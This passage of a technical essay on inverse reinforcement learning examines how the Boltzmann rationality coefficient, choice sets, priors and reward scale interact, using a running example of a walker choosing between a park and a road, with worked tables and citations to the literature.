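The normalising sum includes every option that the observer thinks the demonstrator had. A second gate into the same park was enough to reduce the softmax probability of the road, and near-duplicates also change how much the observer learns. Suppose the park has k almost identical paths, each with a value of 1 under R_park and 0 under R_road, and the road has the opposite values. At β = 1, a single evening changes the odds as follows:

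| Park paths in the sum | An evening in the park: odds on R_park | An evening on the road: odds on R_road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |

With ten park paths in the sum, even a walker who prefers the road would often end up in the park, so an evening there is weak evidence of a preference for the park. An evening on the road is strong evidence of a preference for the road, because the walker passed over ten alternatives. For the record of seven evenings in the park and three on the road, the odds were 55 to 1 in favor of R_park when the park counted as one option. With ten park paths and the same β, they are 52 to 1 in favor of R_road.

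*LESS is More* (2020), by Bobu and colleagues, examines this problem in robotics. Its model accounts for the distances between trajectories, so that similar ones affect the choice together. In a user study, it explained people's behaviour better than the ordinary softmax. With the ordinary softmax, as in the table, a robot learns too little from demonstrations in crowded regions of the trajectory space and too much from those in sparse regions. A robot usually cannot list every possible trajectory, so it samples some, and an uneven sample can create crowded regions that have nothing to do with the person.

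Ziebart and colleagues note that the full sum can diverge when paths may be arbitrarily long, even if every step has a negative reward. Suppose a walker can keep circling the park, with two ways to continue at each step and a reward of −0.5 per step. There are 2^n paths of n steps, and each has weight exp(−0.5βn). At β = 1, the total weight of paths of each length is 1.21 times that of paths one step shorter, so the sum is infinite. At β = 2, the ratio is 0.74 and the sum converges. For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed set of reasonably good paths, which was faster and limited the number of loops.

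The observer may also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If the walker doesn't know about the road, for example, walking through the park one evening is no evidence about which route they would prefer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such mistakes and finds that different kinds affect the inferred reward differently, with some neither helping nor harming on average.

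The meaning of β depends on the number of options, even when the set of options is correct. If one option is better than all the others by 1, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time from two options, 48% from four and 5% from fifty. Ghosal and colleagues use two options for a comparison between trajectories, but a person who stops a robot chooses among all the moments at which they could have stopped it. Equal values of β for these two kinds of feedback therefore do not mean that people are equally likely to give the best answer.

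### The missing term in the 2007 posterior

Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior as exp(α Σ Q*) times the prior, divided by a constant. They say the constant is not a problem because their sampling algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points. P(D) cancels in that ratio, but the sum over the available actions does not, because it varies with the reward function.

Adding 0.1 to the reward of every state raises each Q* by 0.1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. The value gaps stay the same, and so does the behaviour. But with α = 1 and ten observations, the exponent rises by 100, so the printed formula wrongly makes the new reward function e^100 times as probable relative to the prior.

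Raising the reward of a state can never lower any Q*. If the prior is uniform between −R_max and R_max, the reward function that gives R_max to every state therefore always has the highest posterior, whatever the demonstrator did. Under that reward function, all actions are equally good. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the mean of the posterior instead of its peak. The mean can still contain information from the demonstrations, but it is also pushed toward higher rewards.

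Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis thought this ad hoc formula was probably the weakest point of the approach. They read it as a joint statement about the reward function and the policy, for which the exponential had no clear derivation. They acknowledged that a maximum-entropy argument might justify it, but noted that the existing maximum-entropy method did not use the value function in that way. Their own method, which used a softmax normalised in each state, clearly outperformed the earlier one in their experiments. But they also made other changes, including putting a prior on the rationality coefficient, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the normalising term.

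Normalising in each state removes the problem because the added constant cancels. Bajgar and colleagues build this into their 2026 method. The demonstrations provide no information about the common level of the action values in a state, so if one value is higher than expected, the others probably are too. Their method therefore tracks how the uncertain values vary together.

The notation changed slowly. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) still gave the posterior as a constant times exp(αQ*) times the prior. Mandyam and colleagues write only that the likelihood is proportional to exp(αQ*), which is correct only if the missing factor is understood as the sum over actions rather than a constant.

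### A bonus for keeping options open

Many papers replace Q* with soft action values, which include the bonuses for varied choices in the future. The soft value of a state is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a|s) ]

where π is the softmax of β times the soft action values Q, and each Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state. The second term in the brackets, averaged over the actions, is the entropy of the choice divided by β. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the case β = 1, where V(s) simplifies to log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

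The bonus removes the label bias in deterministic environments. In the example with three equal paths and no discounting, the branch that leads to paths 1 and 2 gets a bonus of log 2 / β for the choice still to come. Multiplying by β gives log 2, so the softmax makes this branch twice as likely as path 3, and each path again has a probability of one third. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that Q* and the soft values are invariant to exactly the same changes to the reward function. The two still give different choice probabilities at the same β, so the same finite record of behaviour leads to different posteriors.

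When the entropy bonus in the soft values has weight 1/β, multiplying the equations for those values by β leaves β and the reward only as the product β × reward. Doubling one and halving the other therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. The same is true for Q*, which has no bonus. If the bonus has a fixed nonzero weight, β also appears on its own, so this no longer holds.

Ghosal and colleagues print the soft value with a weight of 1 in place of 1/β, although they keep β in the softmax. For three equal paths without discounting, the probability of taking the branch with two paths is then:

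| β | Q* | Soft values, bonus weight 1/β | Soft values, bonus weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 66.7% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 66.7% | 97.0% |

Doubling the rewards leaves the three paths equal, so halving β from 2 to 1 at the same time should not change the probability of taking the branch, but in the printed version this probability falls from 80% to 66.7%. The printed version also makes a very rational walker behave strangely. At β = 5, the walker would take the branch 72% of the time, just to have a choice later, even if path 3 were worth 0.5 more than either of the other two. That probability is 14% with a weight of 1/β and 8% with Q*.

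The two weights are equal at β = 1, the default that Ghosal and colleagues compare with fitted values. The difference at other values could affect their finding that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at low β, because their formula for comparisons has no entropy bonus. If their program used the weight 1/β, only the printed equation is wrong. If it used the printed weight, the same β described different kinds of demonstrator for demonstrations and for comparisons.

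## Can the coefficient be separated from the size of the rewards?

Suppose the walker takes the park on 16 evenings out of 20. With two options, the softmax makes the log odds of choosing the park equal to β times the gap in value between the park and the road. The observed odds are 16 to 4, so the best-fitting value of β × gap is log 4, or about 1.39. An observer who assumes β = 1 concludes that the park is worth 1.39 more than the road. If the observer assumes β = 5, the estimated gap is 0.28, and if β = 0.1, it is 13.9. Under all three assumptions, the walker is expected to take the park on 80% of evenings, and this record has the same probability, about 1 in 22,000.

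Twenty evenings determine the product of β and the gap only roughly, since values from about 0.3 to 2.5 all fit reasonably well. A longer record would narrow that range, but it would not help the observer separate β from the gap.

### Only the product counts

The same is true with any number of states, actions and steps. If every reward grows by a positive factor c, every discounted sum of rewards grows by c, and the best policy stays the best. Every Q* therefore grows by c as well, and dividing β by c cancels the change:

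exp( (β/c) × c Q*(s, a) ) = exp( β Q*(s, a) )

A demonstrator with large rewards and a low β therefore behaves exactly like one with small rewards and a high β. Soft action values have the same symmetry if the entropy bonus has weight 1/β.

Behaviour does reveal the ratios between reward gaps. If the walker takes the better path 80% of the time at one fork and 94% at another, the log odds are 1.39 and 2.77, so the second gap is twice the first at every β. In the economists' version of the softmax, behaviour also reveals how large a gap is compared with the hidden part of utility. A gap of 1.39 at β = 1 is 1.08 standard deviations of the hidden part, and so is a gap of 0.28 at β = 5. Setting β to 1 means measuring rewards in units of the demonstrator's noise.

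A demonstrator who never errs provides no such unit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which assumes optimal behaviour, lists rescaling among the changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, doubling the rewards while β stays fixed makes mistakes rarer, so an observer who knew β could work out the absolute size of the gaps from the rate of mistakes.

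### The same problem in economics and psychology

Economists who model choices such as bus or train usually write the visible part of utility as a weighted sum of attributes such as travel time and fare. The scale parameter μ, their counterpart of β, multiplies the whole sum. Bierlaire points out in *Note on the scale parameter* that economists can therefore estimate only the product of μ and each weight from the data, so they commonly set μ to 1 and estimate the weights. He adds that the scale still exists, which matters when someone applies the model in a specific context.

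Suppose that in one city the estimated weights are −0.10 per minute and −0.50 per pound, and in another they are −0.05 and −0.25. People in the second city may care half as much about both time and money, or the hidden influences on their choices may vary twice as much. We can't tell which from the estimates, but in both cities a minute is worth 20 pence. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, says that a value of time requires a normalised scale. Any normalisation gives the same value of time, because the scale cancels when the weight on time is divided by the weight on money. The review also requires travel times and fares to be unrelated to the hidden influences, which is a harder condition to meet.

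Psychologists face the same problem when they model how people learn from rewards. In a common model, a person keeps an estimate of each option's value, moves it part of the way towards each reward received, and chooses by a softmax over the estimates. Suppose there are two options, both estimates start at zero, each update moves an estimate 30% of the way, and the person values a win at ρ. The log odds of choosing A are 0.3 × βρ after one win on A and 0.51 × βρ after two. The ratio of these log odds determines the learning rate, but β and ρ appear only as a product. A person with ρ = 1 and β = 3 picks A 71% of the time after the first win, and so does a person with ρ = 3 and β = 1.

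If someone's choices respond only weakly to winning, a researcher using this model therefore cannot tell whether the person enjoys winning less or chooses more randomly. A researcher who sets ρ to 1 for everyone will attribute the whole difference between people to β.

### What unlimited data leave open

Scale is one of two freedoms that remain when the observer has unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the other. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight 1/β, so it uses the soft action values. They assume that the observer knows β, the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the exact policy π. The reward functions that produce this policy are then exactly those of the form

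r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and v is any function that assigns a number to each state.

The formula follows directly from the model when v is the soft value function V. The soft policy is π(a|s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]), so Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s). By definition, Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus γ E[V(s′)]. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives the formula. Cao and colleagues prove that for any v the observer picks, the resulting reward function has v as its soft value function and π as its best policy.

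With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values of v. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, even a perfectly known policy leaves 100 of the 400 numbers free.

The walker takes the park 73.1% of the time at β = 1, and different choices of v give quite different motives for this. If v is 10.31 at the fork, 10 at every later point on the way and 0 at home, the formula returns the original rewards, with 1 for each of the first two steps through the park and 10 for arriving home. Lowering v to 8.41 at the fork and to 9 after the first park step gives the rewards of the walker who dislikes traffic and doesn't care about parks. Setting v to zero everywhere gives −0.31 for turning into the park, −1.31 for turning onto the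 road and 0 for getting home.

These reward functions differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step for some function Φ of the state. After discounting, the first step of a route adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. These terms cancel until only −Φ(s₀) remains, so the total reward of every route from the same starting point changes by the same amount. Setting Φ to 1.9 at the fork, 1 after the first park step and 0 elsewhere turns the rewards of the walker who likes parks into those of the walker who dislikes traffic, and lowers the total for both routes by 1.9.

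In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) credits an earlier version of this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who studied dynamic discrete choice, where people make a series of choices, each affected by hidden shocks. Kang shows that this model and the entropy-regularised one give the same choice probabilities when the shocks average zero and both scales are set to 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where changing the reward on a set that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero also makes no difference.

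### What a wrong coefficient does to the answer

Cao and colleagues take β as known, but their formula also covers an observer who gets it wrong. Suppose the true coefficient is β and the observer assumes β′. The policy is the same, so the term in log π shrinks or grows by the factor β/β′, and the freedom in v absorbs everything else. The inferred reward function is therefore

r′ = (β/β′) × r + a shaping term

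If the walker's true β is 1 and the observer assumes 5, the observer will infer rewards of 0.2 and 2 instead of 1 and 10, up to shaping. Both sets of rewards rank the park above the road. Unlimited data will not correct the mistake, because at every β the model can perfectly fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability.

Economists often remove the freedom in v by fixing the reward of one action in each state, for example at zero, which Kang describes as a normalisation. This leaves β free, because if the road is worth 0 and the log odds of choosing the park are 1, the park is worth 1/β. Restrictions on the form of the reward function don't fix the scale either if the function still satisfies them after being multiplied by a constant. For example, a reward that depends only on the state, or that is a weighted sum of known features, still has that form after doubling. The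 observer needs some information about the absolute size of the rewards, such as a prior that favours small ones.

### Adding a second setting

The walker who likes parks and the one who dislikes traffic behave identically at γ = 0.9, but not if they become less patient. At γ = 0.5, the first values the road at 5 and the park at 4, while the second values them at 3.1 and 2.5.

| Reward function | β | Gap at γ = 0.9 | Takes the park | Gap at γ = 0.5 | Takes the park |
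|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes parks | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | −1 | 26.9% |
| Dislikes traffic | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | −0.6 | 35.4% |
| Likes parks, all rewards doubled | 0.5 | 2 | 73.1% | −2 | 26.9% |

Observing both a patient and an impatient walker therefore separates the first two rows, but not the first and the third.

Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the two settings differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this condition that a computer can run. With n states, the two functions v have 2n unknown values in total, which must satisfy a system of linear equations. The reward is identified up to a constant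 exactly when the matrix of this system has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. On a grid of 100 cells, changing either the discount factor or how often moves went astray was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

The method fails if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. A walker may enjoy sunny evenings, but if the sun shines equally on the park and the road, that enjoyment never affects the choice between them. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases no number of demonstrators can identify the full reward function. In their model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, the matrix had rank 552, but identification required rank 799. They recovered the reward exactly only after restricting it to a weighted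 sum of three known features.

These results assume that the observer knows the coefficient and that both demonstrators share it. "Exactly" therefore means exactly at the assumed coefficient, and an observer who assumed twice the true β would have found weights half as large for the firm. If the demonstrators have different coefficients, the error can affect more than the scale of the weights. Suppose the impatient walker likes parks but has β = 0.6. The gap of −1 gives log odds of −0.6, so this walker takes the park on 35.4% of evenings. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both walkers will conclude that they dislike traffic.

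*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that adding the same amount to every reward is harmless only if the length of each episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. The park takes one step more than the road, so if the rewards stop when the walker gets home, adding 1 to every step raises the gap at γ = 0.9 from 1 to 1.81. If the extra reward continues at home forever, the gap remains 1.

### Two demonstrators with the same reward function

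Suppose a second walker faces the same fork and takes the park on 19 evenings out of 20. The log odds are 2.94, against 1.39 for the first walker. If both have the same reward function, the reward gap is the same for both and cancels when we divide one walker's log odds by the other's. The second walker's β is then about 2.1 times the first's, although neither coefficient is known.

For longer problems, the observer can apply Cao and colleagues' formula to each demonstrator separately, with its own coefficient and its own v, and set the two rewards equal:

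(1/β₁) log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ E[v₁(s′)] = (1/β₂) log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ E[v₂(s′)]

Multiplying both sides by β₁ leaves equations in which the coefficients appear only as the ratio β₁/β₂. Two different ratios could satisfy these equations only if log π₂ were a shaping term, which would make the reward equivalent to zero. The equations therefore determine the ratio unless both demonstrators choose completely at random.

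With ordinary Q* values, the assumptions can also be checked by comparing the ratio of the two walkers' log odds across forks, which should be constant. If it is 2 at one fork and 3 at another, the walkers have different reward functions or at least one of them does not follow the Boltzmann rule. A constant ratio does not establish that the walkers differ in rationality, because the second may be just as careless as the first but care 2.1 times as much about the rewards. Assuming that the rewards are equal in size as well as in pattern rules this out, but behaviour cannot confirm that assumption.

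### Which errors preserve the ranking?

A change of scale is harmless for some purposes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a criterion for which errors are harmless. It considers an observer with unlimited data who assumes that policies come from rewards by a rule f, while the demonstrator really uses a rule g. The observer infers a reward function that would produce the observed policy under f. The rule f is robust to this error if the inferred reward function is always equivalent to the true one and f can produce every policy that g can.

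Skalse and Abate use two standards for the equivalence of reward functions. The weaker requires only that two reward functions have the same optimal policies, while the stronger requires that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two reward functions meet the stronger standard exactly when some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and redistribution of reward among possible next states turns one into the other. For example, one reward function might give a walker 1 for a step in the park whatever the weather, and another might give 2 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. If dry weather and rain are equally likely, the two functions differ only by redistribution.

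Their Theorem 3.2 says that, by the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong β and to nothing else. The true β may even depend on the reward function, as it would if the walker were more careful when more was at stake overall. But it must be the same in every state. Suppose the walker starts equally often at either of two separate forks and chooses more reliably at the second, which is better lit, and the observer assumes β = 1 at both:

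| | True gap | True β | Takes the better path | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fork | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| Second fork | 0.5 | 3 | 81.8% | 1.5 |

The observer finds the better path at each fork but misjudges which mistake loses more reward. A robot that could get only one fork right should choose the first, but the observer's estimates would lead it to choose the second.

The weaker standard is much easier to meet. By Theorem 3.1, the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator gives every action a positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. The walker at the two forks meets this condition, and so does one who takes the better path nine times out of ten however much is at stake. At β = 1 the observer would infer a gap of 2.2 at every fork, which misjudges the stakes but still identifies the better path. The walker who takes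 the road out of habit does not meet the condition, because they take the park on only 40% of evenings even though they prefer it.

Demonstrators who value future variety can also fail the condition, because the entropy bonus may make them favour an action with a lower Q*. An observer who models them with soft values avoids this problem. By the stronger standard, that model is again robust only to a wrong weight on the bonus. A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error by either standard.

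An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer rewards that give the wrong optimal policy. The impatient walker with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, likes parks but usually takes the road. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9 and knows every reward except the one for the first two park steps. To explain a gap of −1, the observer must set that reward to −0.05 instead of 1. With γ = 0.9, the road is then optimal under the inferred rewards, although the park is optimal under the true ones. Skalse and Abate prove that inference with a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities fails both of their standards in general, though they expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar policies.

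The guarantee about β also depends on leaving the size of the rewards open. Suppose the observer considers only R_park and R_road, whose gaps are 1 and −1, and assumes β = 1. These candidates predict that the walker takes the park on 73.1% and 26.9% of evenings, respectively. If the true β is 5, the walker takes it on 99.3%. Skalse and Abate state that robustness carries over to any restricted set of reward functions, but by their own definition it fails here, because neither candidate can produce the observed policy under the assumed β. This observer would still infer R_park, but with other sets of candidates, a wrong β can change which reward function the observer infers.

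### Why assume that β is positive?

The scale symmetry also holds for a negative factor. Multiplying both the rewards and β by −1 leaves their product unchanged, so a walker with R_park and β = 1 behaves like one with the opposite preference and β = −1, who would rather be on the road but tends to choose whatever they like less.

In problems with several steps, this walker also has to choose badly at later steps. Q* assumes the best possible continuation, so the mirror image is exact only if the observer replaces Q* with the value under the worst continuation. Soft values with weight 1/β don't need this replacement, because their formula changes from a soft maximum to a soft minimum when β becomes negative.

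Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant preserves the order of preferences, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it unproblematic. Changing the sign reverses the order, so a robot maximizing the resulting reward would seek out what the person most wants to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the general problem of inferring a reward function R together with a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For each planner p, they define a planner −p that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same policy as (p, R) in every environment.

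Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity does not rule out the mirrored pair. If complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, then a program for (p, R) becomes one for (−p, −R) by adding two minus signs. Some pairs that explain nothing are even simpler, such as a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest code.

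Armstrong and Mindermann consider deterministic policies with no β, but their result also applies to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, where the Boltzmann rule with a positive β excludes the mirrored planner before the observer has seen any data. They call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible reward and that observation alone cannot establish it. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are irrational.

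For most human choices, assuming that β is positive is much safer than assuming any particular value for it. But asking the walker which route they prefer would not prove that β is positive, because the answer is another action. A walker who minimised their reward when answering as well as when walking would name the route with the lower reward.

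## How do the prior and the coefficient trade off?

The walker chose the park on 16 of 20 evenings, which fits best when β × gap is about 1.39. Setting β to 1 therefore fixes the units of reward. Most observers also limit how large rewards can be, through a prior or a convention, which is a second assumption about the same units. The two assumptions can conflict. If β is 0.1 and no gap can exceed 1, the observer has assumed that nobody takes their preferred route more than 52.5% of the time, so no record, however long, can lead to an estimate of 80%.

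### Boxes, unit lengths and lists

When nothing is known about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max for each reward. Suppose the observer considers every gap between −1 and 1 equally likely. At β = 5, the best-fitting gap is 0.28, well within this range. At β = 1, it is 1.39, so the most probable gap is 1, the largest allowed, and the model predicts the park on 73% of evenings. At β = 0.1, the best-fitting gap is ten times larger, but the most probable gap is still 1, and the model predicts the park on only 52.5% of evenings.

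Ramachandran and Amir also suggest a prior that gives equal weight to all real numbers, which avoids choosing R_max. This prior fails if the walker chooses the park every evening. The likelihood then approaches 1 as the gap grows, so the total weight on large gaps is infinite and the posterior does not exist.

Another convention fixes the length of the weight vector. Suppose the park is worth w₁ and the road w₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. The gap can then be at most √2, or about 1.41. The likelihood is highest at these weights:

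| β | Park | Road | Predicted share of park evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 53.5% |
| 1 | 0.83 or 0.55 | −0.55 or −0.83 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.83 or −0.55 | 0.55 or −0.83 | 80% |

Because the weight vector has a fixed length, the two weights cannot both be small. At β = 5, a small gap therefore requires two large, nearly equal weights, so the walker must either like both routes or dislike both. If the city opens a towpath worth 0, an observer who assumes β = 1 ranks it between the park and the road, while one who assumes β = 5 ranks it either last or first. In this example, a wrong β can change the inferred order of preferences as well as the size of the gap.

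*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this convention in Bayesian REX, a method that learns rewards for Atari games from ranked demonstrations. A neural network turns each moment of play into 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In the Atari experiments, the weight vector has length 1 and β is 1. Brown and colleagues say that affine transformations of the rewards do not change the ranking likelihood. Adding a constant to every return does leave it unchanged, but multiplying the returns while β stays fixed changes it.

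Unit-length weights also don't fix the size of a return, because the network's features can have any scale and a return adds them up over a whole game. In the game Beam Rider, the weakest of four test policies had an average predicted return of 17.1, and the next weakest had 22.7. At β = 1, a judge comparing two games with those returns would prefer the one with the higher return with odds of 270 to 1. β = 1 therefore describes a very reliable judge, which suited an experiment that took its rankings from the true game scores. In gridworlds with much smaller returns, Brown and colleagues set β to 50.

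A finite list of candidates limits the scale because it excludes most gaps. If the list contains only R_park and R_road, R_park is more probable at every positive β, and the predicted share rises from 52.5% at β = 0.1 to 99.3% at β = 5. If the list also contains R_same and the priors are equal, the observer in effect rounds the best-fitting gap to 0 or 1. R_same is the most probable candidate when β is above about 3.3, and at β = 5 it is about 530 times as probable as R_park.

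### A Gaussian prior

A Gaussian prior has no walls but makes large gaps less probable. Suppose the prior on the gap g has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If L(β × gap) is the likelihood of the record, the posterior is proportional to

L(βg) × exp( −g² / (2σ²) )

Measuring the gap in prior standard deviations, z = g/σ, turns this into

L(βσz) × exp( −z² / 2 )

The coefficient and the prior width now appear only as the product βσ. The same substitution works for a whole reward function, because every Q* scales with the rewards. An observer who assumes β = 5 and σ = 0.2 will therefore reach the same conclusions as one who assumes β = 1 and σ = 1, except that the gaps the first observer infers will be one fifth as large.

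With a box prior, the strength of the evidence depends on the product β × R_max. Ramachandran and Amir overlook this when they discuss the speed of their sampling algorithm. Their proof of fast convergence requires R_max to shrink in proportion to 1/N for a problem with N states. They say this is not really a restriction, because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But shrinking the box also weakens the evidence unless α, their rationality coefficient, grows to match. Cutting R_max from 1 to 0.01 has the same effect on the posterior, apart from scale, as cutting α to a hundredth of its value. Raising α a hundredfold would restore the original posterior, apart from scale, but their bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with α × N × R_max, so the proof would no longer guarantee fast convergence.

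The product βσ also determines which choice rates the observer expects before seeing any data. At βσ = 0.2, 95% of the prior probability is on park shares between 40% and 60%. At βσ = 1, the range is 12% to 88%. At βσ = 5, more than half of the prior probability is on walkers who take one of the routes at least 95% of the time. With a high β, a wide prior on rewards is therefore a strong assumption that people are nearly consistent, even though it may look neutral.

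### Why the inferred gap rises and then falls

Writing u for β × gap gives the log posterior, up to a constant, as

log L(u) − u² / (2β²σ²)

The likelihood alone would put u at 1.39, and the penalty pulls it toward zero. Raising β makes the penalty weaker, so u moves closer to 1.39. To get back to a gap, the observer divides u by β. For 16 park evenings out of 20 and σ = 1, the results are:

| β | Best-fitting gap without a prior | Most probable gap | Predicted share of park evenings | Approximate posterior standard deviation of the gap |
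|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.57 | 51% | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 55% | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.36 | 66% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 75% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 80% | 0.11 |

At the most probable gap, the pull of the data equals the pull of the prior:

β × (16 − 20p) = g / σ²

where p is the predicted share of park evenings. The bracket is the number of park evenings beyond what the model expects. At a very low β, the model expects about 10 whatever the gap is, so the bracket is close to 6 and the gap is about 6βσ². In this range, a higher β gives the same surplus more force against the prior, and the inferred gap rises.

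At a high β, the prior hardly matters. A gap of 1.39/β can then account for the 80% share, and this gap shrinks as β rises. The inferred gap is largest, at about 1.36, when β is about 0.47.

An inferred gap is therefore hard to interpret without its β. A gap of 1.00 could come from β = 0.2, with the park predicted on 55% of evenings, or from β = 1.13, with the park predicted on 76%. The walker actually takes the park on 80% of evenings. At β = 0.2 the walker looks nearly indifferent because the best-fitting gap of 6.9 is almost seven prior standard deviations from zero, so the prior pulls the estimate far back toward zero.

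More data also weaken the prior's influence. If the walker takes the park on 1,600 evenings out of 2,000, the most probable gap at β = 0.2 rises to 6.4 and the predicted share to 78%. For a fixed observed share, a hundred times as much data changes the predicted share exactly as much as multiplying β by ten, but multiplying β by ten also changes the units of reward, which divides the gap by ten. Raising the whole likelihood to a power is like adding data in that it changes the weight of the prior but not the units.

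With unlimited data, the gap approaches 1.39/β at any finite prior width. The prior delays the effect of a wrong β on the size of the reward but does not correct it.

### A penalty as a prior

Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states are likely to have negligible rewards. A Laplacian prior on the gap is proportional to exp(−|g|/b), where b is its width. It pulls the gap toward zero with the same force at every positive gap, whereas a Gaussian prior pulls harder as the gap grows. With b = 1, the balance for the walker becomes β × (16 − 20p) = 1. The surplus of six evenings outweighs the prior only if 6β is greater than 1, so the most probable gap is exactly zero when β is below 1/6. The most probable gap is 1.00 at β = 0.2, 1.10 at β = 1 and 0.26 at β = 5.

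Like the prior, Ng and Russell's method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* tends to set rewards to exactly zero. Its objective separates the demonstrator's actions from the alternatives, limits each reward by R_max, and adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, raising λ gives a simpler reward function, with nonzero rewards in only a few states.

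Ramachandran and Amir state in Theorem 2, without printing a proof, that this method is equivalent to finding the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. In their formula, the log posterior is α times the sum of the action values, minus the sum of the absolute rewards divided by b. Dividing by α turns the last term into a penalty with weight λ = 1/(αb). Doubling α, the trust in the demonstrator, therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty weight.

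The penalties match, but the measures of fit do not. Suppose the walker always takes the park, the observer counts this as one choice, and every reward is between −1 and 1. With α and β equal to 1 and a penalty of 0.5, the three objectives give different answers:

| Objective | Park | Road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value difference minus the penalty, as in Ng and Russell | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Ramachandran and Amir's printed posterior | 1 | 0 | 1 |
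| Softmax likelihood with the same Laplacian prior | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the softmax row, both rewards stay at zero because any gap between them would improve the fit by less than the penalty it adds. As the gap grows, the value difference keeps growing, but the softmax fit improves less and less once it predicts the choice. The equivalence is best understood as a match between the penalty and the prior.

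In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim extended this idea to several other methods. They write the likelihood as proportional to exp(β × f), where f measures how well a reward function fits the behaviour, and choose f and the prior to reproduce each method. For example, they use a Gaussian prior for maximum margin planning and a uniform one for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward function depends on the β inside a softmax but not on this outer β, because multiplying f by a positive number does not move its peak.

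### The mean and the maximum

An observer who needs a single reward function can take the most probable one or the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir argue for the mean, because the posterior often has several peaks. Their Theorem 3 states that an observer who wants to act well under the unknown reward function minimises the expected policy loss by following the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. Policy loss is the value lost by not following the best policy for the true reward function.

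The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. The policy's average value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the average reward, so the policy that is best under the average reward also has the highest average value.

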